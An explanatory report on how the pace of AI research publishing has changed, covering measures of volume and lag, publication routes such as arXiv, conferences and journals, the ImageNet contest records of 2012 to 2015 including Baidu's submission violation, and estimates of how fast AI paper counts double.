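# How AI research publishing sped up, from landmark papers years apart to weekly and daily output

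## What it means for research to come out faster

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) reaches the public mainly as papers, in which a team describes a method, tests it and compares it with earlier work. Most of these papers now concern machine learning, the branch of AI whose programs learn from data instead of following rules a person wrote. The number of papers has risen steeply since the 1990s, and people in the field tend to say that an important paper used to come out every six months, or every few years, and that one now comes out every week.

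Some people who think AI research is coming out faster point to the number of papers, and others to the time between releases. *AI Fatigue*, a 2025 opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, put the number of AI papers published in December 2024 at more than 6,000 and estimated that someone reading four hours a day would get through about 8% of them. The computer scientist Hany Farid, quoted in Futurism, thinks an average reader has "no chance" of following the literature. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever*, noted that three years separated OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4, while the company's o3 followed its predecessor after three and a half months. That comparison is shaky because OpenAI also released ChatGPT between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so only the longer interval skips a release.

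### Volume, gap and lag

"Faster" can mean at least three things. Total volume is the number of papers that come out in a year. The gap is the average time between one important paper and the next. Follow-on lag is the time between a result and the first work that builds on it. These measures don't always change together. If twice as many people do the same kind of study, volume doubles, but the lag may not change. The lag can also fall sharply without any increase in volume, for example if authors start to circulate drafts a year before a journal prints them.

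Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) measured all three in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, using 116,813 AI preprints posted to arXiv from 1993 to 2019. Preprints are papers made public before, or without, peer review, and arXiv is the free server where most machine-learning papers first appear. To get the average gap for a year, the researchers sorted its preprints by submission time and averaged the intervals between consecutive ones. For 2019, the average gap was 0.262 hours, or 3.8 preprints an hour.

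The gaps between consecutive preprints in a year add up to the time from the first to the last, so the average gap is roughly one year divided by the number of preprints. For papers in general, the average gap and the number of papers therefore measure the same thing. The gap adds information only when someone selects the important papers.

Tang and colleagues called a preprint "high-impact" if it was among the 20% of their whole collection most cited by later papers. The average gap between high-impact preprints fell from about 67 days in 1994 to under ten hours from 2015 on. They measured lag as the time to a preprint's first citation, which fell from around a year and a half in 2000–2007 to about a year in 2008–2013, and to between six and eleven weeks in 2019.

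The 2019 figure is too low, perhaps by a lot. The team downloaded its preprints in February 2020, so a preprint from November 2019 had only three months to be cited, and the average leaves out any first cited after the download. The earlier decline doesn't have this problem. A first citation is also weak evidence of follow-on work, since authors often cite papers in passing.

### The routes to publication

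How short the lag can get depends on how soon others can read the result, which varies enormously by publishing route, with preprints the quickest. Under arXiv's schedule, *Availability of submissions*, a paper that arrives shortly before 14:00 Eastern time on a Tuesday goes public at 20:00 that evening, and one that arrives just after 14:00 waits until Wednesday evening. arXiv announces no papers on Fridays or Saturdays, so the longest ordinary wait is a little over three days. Moderators can hold a paper for longer, though they do not referee it.

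Conferences do referee papers, and in machine learning they matter more than journals. NeurIPS, one of the largest, set a deadline of May 6 for its 2026 edition and sent authors its decisions 141 days later, on September 24. The main conference opens on December 8, seven months after the deadline. ICLR, another major conference, is quicker. It accepted submissions until September 25, 2026, and decisions are due 82 days later, on December 16. Neither figure includes the time a finished paper waits for a deadline. A team that finishes on May 7 has missed NeurIPS by a day and has to look for another conference. But ICLR lets authors post to arXiv during review, so a paper can be months old and widely read by the time the conference accepts it.

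Journals tend to take longer still. In *Transparent Publishing* (2026), the editors of the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research reported an expected 41.7 weeks from submission to acceptance, allowing for a possible round of revision. At Nature Machine Intelligence the median was 255 days, according to Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile*, which drew on 36 articles from 2024 and 2025. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), founded in 2022, has no deadlines and advertises its speed. Zachary Robertson's *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take* found a median of 45 days across 4,865 decisions, but it counted from the third review, so the full wait is longer.

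One result can be published through two of these routes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, posted their work on the reasoning model R1 as a preprint in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* appeared in Nature 238 days later, on September 17, so dating the result by its journal version would place it eight months late. Science News called the outside scrutiny of the Nature version "a rarity for an AI company".

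Companies more often write their own reports, which follow no set timetable. A report can come out on the day of a product launch, weeks later, or never. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. The newspaper's account of the stricter vetting relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). This kind of delay happens before the paper enters any public route, so the dates on the finished paper do not show it.

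### From one every six months to one a week

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year doubles at regular intervals. If N₀ is the number of papers a year at the start, t the time since then and T the doubling time, the number of papers a year at time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

and the average gap between papers is

gap = 1 / rate

An increase from one paper every six months to one a week is a 26-fold rise, from 2 a year to 52. That is about 4.7 doublings, which take about 9.4 years if the rate doubles every two years. For someone who remembers one important paper every three years, reaching one a week is a 156-fold rise, or about 7.3 doublings, which take between fourteen and fifteen years at the same pace.

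Steady growth can therefore produce the common impression in a decade or so, without any sudden break, though it may not feel steady. The gap between papers falls from 26 weeks to 13 after two years, six and a half after four, about three after six, and a little over a week and a half after eight. Because most of the shortening comes early and most of the extra papers come late, a researcher who attends to the gap and a colleague who attends to the pile of unread papers could disagree about when things sped up, even though the growth rate never changed.

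The doubling time for AI research output depends on what is counted. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, found that the monthly number of papers in four of arXiv's AI and machine-learning categories doubled roughly every 23 months. The five conferences in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a doubling about every three years. (One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the starting figure is low and the true doubling time is a bit longer.) Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, studied AI patents and publications over a longer period and found a doubling time of ten years. At these three rates, a 26-fold rise takes nine, fourteen and forty-seven years.

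### A fixed share of a growing pile

Suppose that 1% of papers always count as important. In a year with 200 papers, 2 are important, or one every six months. In a year with 5,200 papers, 52 are important, or one a week. The growth in the number of papers is enough to produce the speedup people describe, even if the average paper is no better and no researcher works faster.

The number of important papers is the total number published multiplied by the share that count as important, and we can't tell from the gap between them alone which of the two has changed. The share could even have fallen. If only 0.5% of papers now counted as important, a field that published 10,400 a year would still produce one important paper a week.

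If "important" refers to a fixed standard, 52 important papers should move a field further than 2 did, however many forgettable papers came out alongside them. Often the standard shifts, though. If readers call a paper important when it stands out from the rest of that year's papers, then a roughly fixed share will be important by definition, and the gap between important papers will shrink as more papers are published. The high-impact label that Tang and colleagues used is partly open to this objection, since it was going to apply to one preprint in five whatever the preprints contained.

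A fixed threshold, such as 1,000 citations, is easier to reach in a field with 26 times as many papers. The threshold is also a matter of choice. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of notable AI models, counts a model as highly cited at 1,000 citations in one description of its database, but at 5,000 in its documentation.

### Hindsight

Lists of landmark papers from the 1990s leave out most of what excited people at the time, because decades of later work have shown which papers mattered. This month's papers haven't yet gone through that selection.

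This can make a field appear to speed up when it hasn't. Imagine a field with constant output, where researchers hail 52 papers as important every year and 2 of those still look important thirty years later. Comparing the papers from thirty years ago that still look important with this year's candidates would show an increase from one important paper every six months to one a week. This is the same 26-fold rise as before, but without any growth in volume.

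Sifting through papers also means checking whether their results hold up. An article from SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, described a 2019 study that reproduced seven neural-network recommendation systems, the kind streaming services use. Six of them failed to beat much simpler methods from years earlier once those older methods were properly tuned, so at most one of the seven advances reported in the original papers held up.

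Careful compilers run into the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* covers 139 machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2021. The team chose them by what it called a subjective criterion of notability, informed by citation counts above 1,000, awards, and whether other work had cited a paper as seminal. It acknowledged that its selection leaned towards recent systems and academic publications. Of the 139 systems, 114 date from 2000 or later. Some of that imbalance reflects the field itself and some reflects the team's choices, but the list alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

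Hindsight can also bias comparisons against recent work, because citations take years to build up. A list with a citation threshold leaves out good recent papers, while a list drawn from this week's headlines includes too many. A fairer comparison would use the same delay for both periods, comparing what researchers in 2006 thought of papers from 1996 with what researchers in 2026 think of papers from 2016. With that ten-year delay, papers from 2026 couldn't be included until 2036.

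### A major model without a paper

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and said that it beat competitors by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks, the fixed tests developers use to compare models. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that the release came without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks later. If a company announces a major model in a blog post and publishes nothing else about it, has research come out faster?

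Counting models announced only in blog posts does not change the total number of papers, but it does change the measured gap between landmarks. A list of landmark papers leaves those models out. Epoch AI can include them, because it requires only "reliable documentation" that a model exists and matters to machine learning, and then counts the model as notable if, for instance, its training cost more than a million dollars. Either papers or models can be a defensible unit, but a comparison over time should use the same one throughout. People who feel that something important arrives every week probably switch units, counting product launches along with papers today but remembering only papers from the 1990s. Part of the shrinking gap would then come from counting more kinds of releases.

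Follow-on lag depends on whether researchers want to test a model or build on its method. If the company opens the model to the public, outside researchers can test it the same day, and the first paper to report its scores may appear within the week. To build on an undisclosed method, they have to wait for the company to describe it or work it out themselves.

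## Neural-network landmarks, 1986 to 2015

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network gives the right answers on examples. Histories of the field usually include these six results.

| Year | Landmark | What it did | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Backpropagation (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams) | Trained several layers at once by working out how much each weight contributed to an error | – |
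| 1989 | Convolutional networks (LeCun and colleagues) | Read handwritten digits by passing small learned filters across an image | 3 |
| 1997 | LSTM (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber) | Let a network retain information over long sequences, such as speech | 8 |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 (LeCun and colleagues) | Developed convolutional networks far enough to read bank cheques | 1 |
| 2006 | Deep belief networks (Hinton, Osindero and Teh) | Trained deep networks one layer at a time before adjusting the whole | 8 |
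| 2012 | AlexNet (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) | Won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 6 |

The five gaps add up to 26 years, an average of 5.2. At one landmark a week, the same run would take five weeks.

A longer list would have a shorter average gap between papers. The reading list of Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, also includes George Cybenko's 1989 proof that a neural network can approximate any continuous function. Adding that paper lowers the average gap to 4.3 years.

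### Why the gaps were so long

AlexNet was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, techniques that were then 23 and 26 years old. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, its authors explained that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s. Most labelled image collections held tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009, grew to more than 15 million. Even then, AlexNet took five to six days to train on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks.

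Few researchers expected more data to help. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that a mentor told Li in 2007 she had taken the idea "way too far". Neural networks were also unpopular in computer vision. According to the AlexNet prologue, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators around 2012 on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

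Yearly conferences and slow peer review added a year or two of delay, which is small compared with 23 years. Even if journals had printed every paper overnight, convolutional networks would still have lacked a large dataset and the hardware to train on it.

### What a list from 2011 would look like

Part of the gap between landmark papers is an effect of hindsight. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describes the two leading entries from the contest's first year, 2010. Both teams computed hand-designed features of each image, such as the directions of its edges, and passed them to a learning program simpler than a deep neural network. For the main techniques, the organisers cite papers from 2004, 2006, 2007 and 2010, which are two years apart on average.

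A vision researcher in 2011 might well have called those four papers landmarks. A year later, AlexNet made most of that work look like a dead end, and histories of the field left it out. The comparison is rough, because nobody voted for those four papers, but it suggests that the years from 2004 to 2010 felt busier at the time than the table's single landmark for that period implies.

The dates are also debatable. For backpropagation, the AlexNet paper cites work from 1974 and 1976, and a list that started in 1974 would have a first gap of 15 years. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the inventors of LSTM, objects to the claim that mainstream researchers had largely forsaken convolutional networks until 2012. Convolutional networks running on GPUs had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011, doing twice as well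 as humans and three times as well as the nearest rival program. Schmidhuber has a stake in this, since the winning system came from his own group, but the result predates AlexNet. Counting it would split the last gap on the list into gaps of five years and one year.

### A contest once a year

From 2010, the ImageNet contest put image-recognition research on a regular schedule. Every team received the same training images, about 1.2 million sorted into 1,000 categories. Each team then ran its program on separate test images and sent its answers to the organisers, who kept the correct labels secret.

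The program made five guesses for each test image and got the image right if any of them matched the label. Many photographs show several objects but carry only one label, and the extra guesses meant that a program could name an unlabelled object without penalty. The score was the top-5 error rate:

top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of test images, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. The minimum over the five guesses is 0 if any of them is right. On the 100,000 test images, an error of 5% means 5,000 images with no correct guess. The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and penalising mistaking one dog breed for another less than mistaking a dog for a ship. All three measures ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the simplest, top-5.

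The 2011 ImageNet winner, from Xerox, still used hand-designed features. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, the 60-million-weight network that beat it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus projected the activity inside AlexNet back into image form to see what each layer responded to, and used what they saw to find better designs. Zeiler's company, Clarifai, won in 2013 by averaging the predictions of several such networks.

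In 2014 the top two teams both used deeper networks than AlexNet, which had eight layers of weights. VGG, from the University of Oxford, had up to 19 and came second to Google's 22-layer GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet, the subject of *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), applied filters of several sizes side by side. According to *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018), it was not obvious until VGG that deeper networks generally do better. The 2015 winner was ResNet, a 152-layer network from Microsoft that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) presented in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*.

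| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | 25.8% | – |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 46% |

Some accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, which belongs to an entry that also trained on extra ImageNet pictures. The runner-up in 2012 scored 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so without AlexNet the record would probably have stood still that year. (The organisers had replaced some of the categories, but they consider the years comparable.)

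Convolutional networks had lacked sufficient data and hardware for 23 years, but once both were available, they took over the contest within a year. The first three contests attracted 21 teams in total. The 2013 contest attracted 24, the vast majority using deep convolutional networks, and the 2014 contest attracted 36. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had released their GPU code, so other teams didn't have to write their own.

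### Three records in 29 days

The contest took place once a year, but teams could claim new records between contests. They could send answers to the organisers' test server up to twice a week, get an official score, and post a preprint at once. In early 2015 three companies did this in quick succession.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, went first. On January 13, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) posted *Deep Image*, which cut the error from GoogLeNet's 6.66% to 5.98%. They had built a supercomputer with 144 GPUs and used it to train larger networks on heavily altered copies of the training images, with shifted colours or distorted shapes. They called this a "brute force" approach. Training on 32 GPUs reached a given accuracy almost 25 times as fast as training on one, so the team could try more ideas.

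Twenty-four days later, on February 6, the Microsoft team that would later build ResNet reported 4.94%. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, had changed what each unit does with a negative input. In AlexNet a unit outputs zero in that case. In the new network it multiplies the input by a small number, a, that the network learns along with its weights:

f(y) = max(0, y) + a × min(0, y)

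The team also worked out how large the random starting weights should be so that signals neither vanish nor explode as they pass through many layers.

Google followed on February 11, five days after Microsoft. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) rescaled the inputs to each layer during training to keep their average and spread steady. With this and a few related changes, a network matched the accuracy of an earlier Google model in 2.1 million training steps instead of 31 million. Six such networks combined had an error of 4.82%, according to the March 2 version of the paper.

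Microsoft and Google had been working on the same test at the same time, so the five days between their records don't measure how long one took to build on the other's work. Google can't have built its system in response to Microsoft's, since Microsoft's larger networks alone took three to four weeks to train. Ioffe and Szegedy added Microsoft's result to their paper as the figure to beat.

Google's lead over Microsoft was also tiny, at 0.12 percentage points, or 120 images in 100,000. The organisers had put the 99.9% confidence interval for GoogLeNet's error at 6.40% to 6.92%, about a quarter of a point on either side, so the lead was too small to show which system was better.

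Both companies announced that they had beaten human performance, which the organisers put at a 5.1% error rate. That figure came from one trained person who labelled 1,500 test images. With a sample that small, the 95% margin of error is more than one percentage point each way, and Microsoft's system was ahead by 0.16 points. Kaiming He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not mean machines saw better than people in general.

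### How Baidu broke the rules

In May 2015 Baidu posted a new version of its paper reporting an error of 4.58%, another record. On May 19 the ImageNet organisers announced that one group had used multiple accounts to get around the limit of two submissions a week. They did not name the group until June 2, when they identified it as a Baidu team. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

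Repeated testing gives a team two advantages. It can keep the best-scoring of many similar versions, and it can use the test results to guide its research. To estimate the first advantage, suppose that 200 versions of a system all have a true error rate of 5%. On 100,000 images, chance alone would spread their measured error rates with a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points, and the lowest of the 200 would understate the true error by about 0.2 points. The real advantage would be smaller, because similar versions make many of the same mistakes. Still, Baidu's May lead over Google was only 0.24 points.

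The organisers ruled that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked the company not to submit for 12 months. Baidu apologised for what it called a mistake and later dismissed Ren Wu, who had led the work. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless". The violations began more than six weeks before the January preprint, so the 5.98% result is also in doubt. Excluding Baidu's results leaves two records from early 2015, set five days apart.

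### From the February preprints to ResNet

The February work did lead to something, and here the lag is measurable. In their February paper the Microsoft researchers reported a puzzle. Their method of setting the starting weights let them train a 30-layer network, but it did worse than one with 14 layers. In December they returned with an explanation of sorts and a fix. A deeper network should never have to do worse, because its extra layers could simply pass their input along unchanged, but in practice training struggled to find that solution. ResNet makes it easy by adding each block's input x to its output:

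y = F(x) + x

The block only has to learn F(x) = 0 to pass its input along. Going from 18 layers to 34 raised the error on the first guess from 27.9% to 28.5% without these shortcuts, but lowered it from 27.9% to 25.0% with them.

ResNet used both Google's normalization method and Microsoft's own method for setting starting weights, ten months after preprints introduced them. The paper went up on December 10, 2015, the day that year's results appeared on the ImageNet contest page. Because it was a preprint, researchers could read it a week before the workshop where the winners explained their methods.

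Later accounts already omit some of this period's results. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists the contest winners by year and names ResNet as the first system to beat the human error rate. Two preprints had done so by the same measure in February 2015. Because they were never contest entries, the list omits them and shows only one landmark for a busy year.

### What a shared benchmark does to a field

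The 2015 race shows why a benchmark speeds up publication. A team doesn't have to collect its own images or rerun its rivals' systems, because the data and scores are already available. It can state its advance in one number, which readers can accept without agreeing with the team's theory of why the method works.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, contrast benchmarking with how most sciences judge new work. In most sciences, researchers weigh a result on many qualities, such as novelty, cost and how well it explains things, and reach a judgment over years as they use or ignore it. A benchmark measures one quality immediately. Koch and Peterson trace the practice in AI to the late 1980s, when disappointed US government funders began to demand measurable progress. They argue that it let the field absorb new people quickly, which is consistent with the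 jump in contest teams after 2012.

Koch and Peterson also argue that the field gave up variety for speed and became an "epistemic monoculture". When researchers are judged by accuracy on a test, they have little reason to explore methods that are easier to explain or cheaper to run but score worse at first. Koch and Peterson conclude from interviews and computational analysis that deep learning grew at the expense of other lines of research, and won mainly because it could use more data and computing power.

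The ImageNet contest only partly supports this objection. The field did narrow, and almost every team in 2014 used convolutional networks. But in 2012 there was a narrow consensus against neural networks, and a benchmark score broke it while expert reviewers were still rejecting neural-network papers. Researchers did not always neglect explanation either, since Zeiler and Fergus set out to understand AlexNet and ended up improving on it.

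It's also reasonable to drop a method that misclassifies 26% of the images when another misclassifies 7%. But the contest results don't show how well the abandoned methods would have done with the same GPUs and the same number of people working on them, because hardly anyone was entering those methods by 2014.

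## Preprints on arXiv, 1991 to 2024

The companies that set ImageNet records in early 2015 posted their papers on arXiv instead of waiting for a conference. Physicists and mathematicians already did this on arXiv, which had been running since 1991. arXiv had received 2,980,812 papers by March 12, 2026, according to its *Monthly Submissions* page.

### How a paper gets onto arXiv

Since 2004, anyone submitting to an arXiv subject category for the first time has needed an endorsement. arXiv endorses some people automatically, for instance because of their university or earlier papers. Everyone else needs an established author in the field to vouch for them. The endorser should know the submitter or look at the paper, but doesn't have to read it in detail or check that it is correct.

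The author also chooses a category. According to arXiv's list of categories, *Computer Science*, cs.AI (artificial intelligence) covers all of AI except vision, robotics, machine learning, language and multi-agent systems, which have their own categories. Counting only cs.AI papers therefore misses most AI research. Authors can cross-list a paper in other categories, and it then appears in those mailings too.

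Next, a volunteer moderator who knows the subject quickly checks that the paper is in a suitable category and likely to interest researchers, but nobody checks whether the results are right. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, if the paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it. Moderators can turn away course projects, research proposals and papers without original research. arXiv also now limits each author to two new papers a month.

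arXiv announces the paper at its next evening release and emails the list to subscribers. The authors can add new versions later, but they normally can't have the paper removed. Its identifier shows the month in which it went public, and arXiv does not back-date identifiers.

### How machine learning took it up

Computer scientists were slow to use arXiv. *Article statistics for 1995* lists 254 computer-science papers, including five in September. In 1998 the Association for Computing Machinery and arXiv set up a joint repository for the field, but for another decade most researchers preferred to put papers on their own web pages, according to Sutton and Gong (2017) in *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science*. arXiv alerts other researchers to new papers, while they have to know to look on a personal page.

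Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, wanted every paper to go first to arXiv or a similar site. *Future Publication Models @ NIPS*, a blog post about a discussion at the conference now called NeurIPS, lists the arguments. LeCun's plan would reduce reviewers' workload and let researchers build on each other's work immediately. But arXiv doesn't accept anonymous papers, so the plan conflicted with double-blind review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper.

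In 2013 ICLR, a new conference, had authors post their papers on arXiv before review and send the organisers a link. Its *Call for Papers* set a deadline of January 15 for the "initial arXiv submission", so the papers were public about three and a half months before the conference opened on May 2. The appointed reviewers stayed anonymous, but their reviews were public, and anyone else could comment under their own name. Authors could reply and revise as often as they liked. ICLR's *Publication Model* argued that influential ideas sometimes spent months or years in "reviewing purgatory", and that the conference should separate spreading a result from judging it. Submissions rose from 67 in 2013 to 647 in 2017 and kept rising. In 2018 ICLR moved to double-blind review.

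Sutton and Gong measured how common it had become to post computer-science papers on arXiv by searching it for 82,427 papers from 63 selective conferences between 2007 and 2017. A raw count of arXiv papers would have been misleading because it also rises when the field has more researchers. They counted a match if the titles were identical and the author lists shared at least one name. From hand checks, they estimated that this method found 94% of the papers that were on arXiv.

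The share of papers on arXiv rose from under 1% in 2007 to 23% in 2017. It was over 60% in machine learning and theoretical computer science, but almost zero in some areas. For 17 of the 2017 conferences, Sutton and Gong also checked whether authors had posted their paper before they knew if it was accepted. The table shows six of these conferences.

| Conference in 2017 | Subject | Papers on arXiv | On arXiv before the decision |
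|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | Machine learning | 65% | 48% |
| ACL | Language | 46% | 9% |
| EMNLP | Language | 41% | 15% |
| KDD | Data mining | 25% | 17% |
| AAAI | AI in general | 25% | 12% |
| ICRA | Robotics | 15% | 11% |

Only the last column concerns speed, because a paper posted after acceptance reaches more readers but doesn't reach them before review ends. Almost half of ICML's papers were public before the decision, compared with fewer than one in ten at ACL.

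Other counts for machine learning are similar. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) found over 55% of the 2017 NeurIPS papers on arXiv. In *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, Wang et al. (2021) matched 701 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2019 to arXiv papers, and authors had posted 532 of these (76%) before the decision. These studies all start from particular conferences, and *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) objects that matching against top conferences misses preprints published in journals and elsewhere.

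### What a preprint saves

Suppose one team finishes a new method and two other teams improve on it in turn, each taking three months from when it can read the previous paper. If every paper stays private during five months of conference review, readers see the original in month 5, the first improvement in month 13 and the second in month 21. If the teams post preprints as soon as they finish, readers see the papers in months 0, 3 and 6. Preprints shorten the gap between papers from eight months to three, even though each team's work takes just as long.

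The actual time saved can be greater, because this example assumes that every paper is accepted on its first submission. Selective computer-science conferences typically accept 10% to 30% of submissions, and a rejected team may wait several months for the next deadline. Sutton and Gong call repeated rejection "conference ping-pong". They also report that follow-on work sometimes appears in the same conference session as the paper it builds on.

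A field can cut the review delay out of the chain only once, though, so preprints can explain a fall in the follow-on lag but not why researchers keep writing more papers decade after decade.

Researchers also benefit from posting a preprint first. If two teams send the same idea to the same conference, their papers come out together, so finishing a month early gains a team little. On arXiv, the posting dates publicly show which paper came first. The later paper looks like follow-on work, and reviewers may ask how it compares with the earlier one. Because a rival could post at any time, holding back a finished result for another month of checks is risky.

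### The ACL embargo

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language processing, tried to limit preprints to protect double-blind review. From 2018 it imposed an anonymity period that began one month before the submission deadline and ended with the decision. If authors posted or updated a preprint under their names during that period, ACL rejected the paper. Authors could post a preprint before the period began, but had to declare it and were not supposed to publicise it further.

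The embargo probably led teams to race to post before it began. A team that finished five weeks before the deadline could post its paper immediately, but one that finished three weeks before had to wait until the review was over, while competitors planning to submit to ICML or ICLR could post at any time. ACL banned updates to stop "flag planting", in which authors post a placeholder early and fill in the research later.

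Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, found some support for ACL's concern. More than a third of the reviewers they surveyed said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. They found less support for the fear that preprints mostly help famous institutions. Preprints from the ten top-ranked affiliations had a visibility of about 11% at ICML, compared with 7% for the rest. At EC, a conference on economics and computation, the figures were 22% and 18%.

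ACL dropped the embargo starting with its February 15, 2024 deadline. Papers still go to reviewers without names, but authors can now post and discuss their work under their own names at any time. ACL warns them not to overpublicise it, and reviewers have to disclose what they already know about a paper. The rules also take some pressure off the slower team in a close race, because authors don't have to make a detailed comparison with work that came out less than three months before the deadline.

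It is unclear how much the embargo slowed the field. ACL authors rarely posted preprints before a decision even in 2017, when the conference only required them to declare any they had posted, so the rule may have mostly formalised what they already did.

### One AI preprint every 16 minutes

Tang and colleagues, whose figures on gaps and citations came up earlier, collected preprints from eight arXiv categories and linked them to Semantic Scholar, a database of papers and citations. They defined three indicators. Average Time Interval is the average gap between consecutive preprints, and Innovation Speed (IS) is its inverse, the number of preprints per hour. "Innovation" is a generous word for it, since IS counts a forgettable preprint the same as an important one. The third indicator, Update Speed (US), concerns revisions. For a single preprint it is

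US = number of versions / (time of last version − time of first)

In 1994 arXiv received an AI preprint about every 39 hours. By 2019 it received one every 16 minutes, over 148 times the 1994 rate. From 1993 to 1999, authors submitted AI preprints on 27% of days. That share rose to 48% in 2000–2007 and 92% in 2008–2013, and from 2014 there was at least one every day. Daily output of AI preprints, regardless of quality, therefore began around the time deep networks entered the ImageNet contest.

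For deep learning in 2019, Tang and colleagues give one preprint every 0.87 hours, but also an Innovation Speed of 1.49 an hour, which would mean one every 0.67 hours. The 1,064-fold increase they report since 1994 fits the rate of 1.49 an hour.

They also found that 46,097 researchers posted their first AI preprint in 2019, or 5.26 an hour, about 175 times the rate in the 1990s. New authors therefore increased roughly in step with preprints, as one would expect if the field grew mainly by adding people. But "new" here means new to AI on arXiv, so a researcher who had published at conferences for twenty years and posted a first preprint in 2019 would count as new.

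About a third of the AI preprints from 2019 had at least two updates, while few from the 1990s had any. Among those with updates, a new version came every 41 days on average. Like the 2019 citation lag, that figure is probably too low, because the data end in February 2020. Tang and colleagues attribute the updates to authors' urge to be first or to win recognition early. Their data fit that explanation, but authors also revise preprints after reviewers comment on them, and the number of versions doesn't show why a preprint was revised.

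### Why estimates of the doubling time differ

arXiv as a whole grew much more slowly than its AI categories. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, and the doubling time T over those eight years is

T = years / log₂(end ÷ start) = 8 / log₂(20,569 ÷ 9,869) ≈ 7.5 years

The estimate is rough because it relies on only two months, though using September both times avoids seasonal differences. Growth has been much faster since 2024.

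Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* counted 5,478 AI papers in seven arXiv categories in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, a doubling every 1.9 years. This is nearly the same as the 23 months Krenn and colleagues found using four categories, which left out vision and language. At these rates, the number of AI papers doubles about four times in the time arXiv as a whole takes to double once.

One reason for the contrast is that physicists already used arXiv heavily. *Is preprint the future of science?* (2021) found preprints for 70% of the papers in the journal Physical Review D from 1991 to 2020, and for only 32% of NeurIPS papers. The contrast could last only if AI came to dominate arXiv. If the seven AI categories had kept doubling every 1.9 years, they would have taken in about 150,000 papers in 2024, or roughly 60% of arXiv's total at its September pace.

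Counts that include journals and conferences give much longer doubling times. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the number of AI publications at about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, a doubling every 8.2 years. In 2024 the number rose by 6.3%, and at that rate it would take more than 11 years to double. The table compares these estimates with others, including the ten-year figure from Douglas and Verstyuk.

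| Source | What it counts | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition | Seven arXiv categories | 2015–2020 | 1.9 years |
| Krenn and colleagues | Four arXiv categories | To about 2020 | 1.9 years |
| Tang and colleagues | Eight arXiv categories | 1994–2019 | 3.5 years |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition | Peer-reviewed AI papers in the Scopus database | 2000–2019 | 5.3 years |
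| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | AI publications in the OpenAlex database | 2013–2024 | 8.2 years |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | AI patents and publications | A longer period | 10 years |

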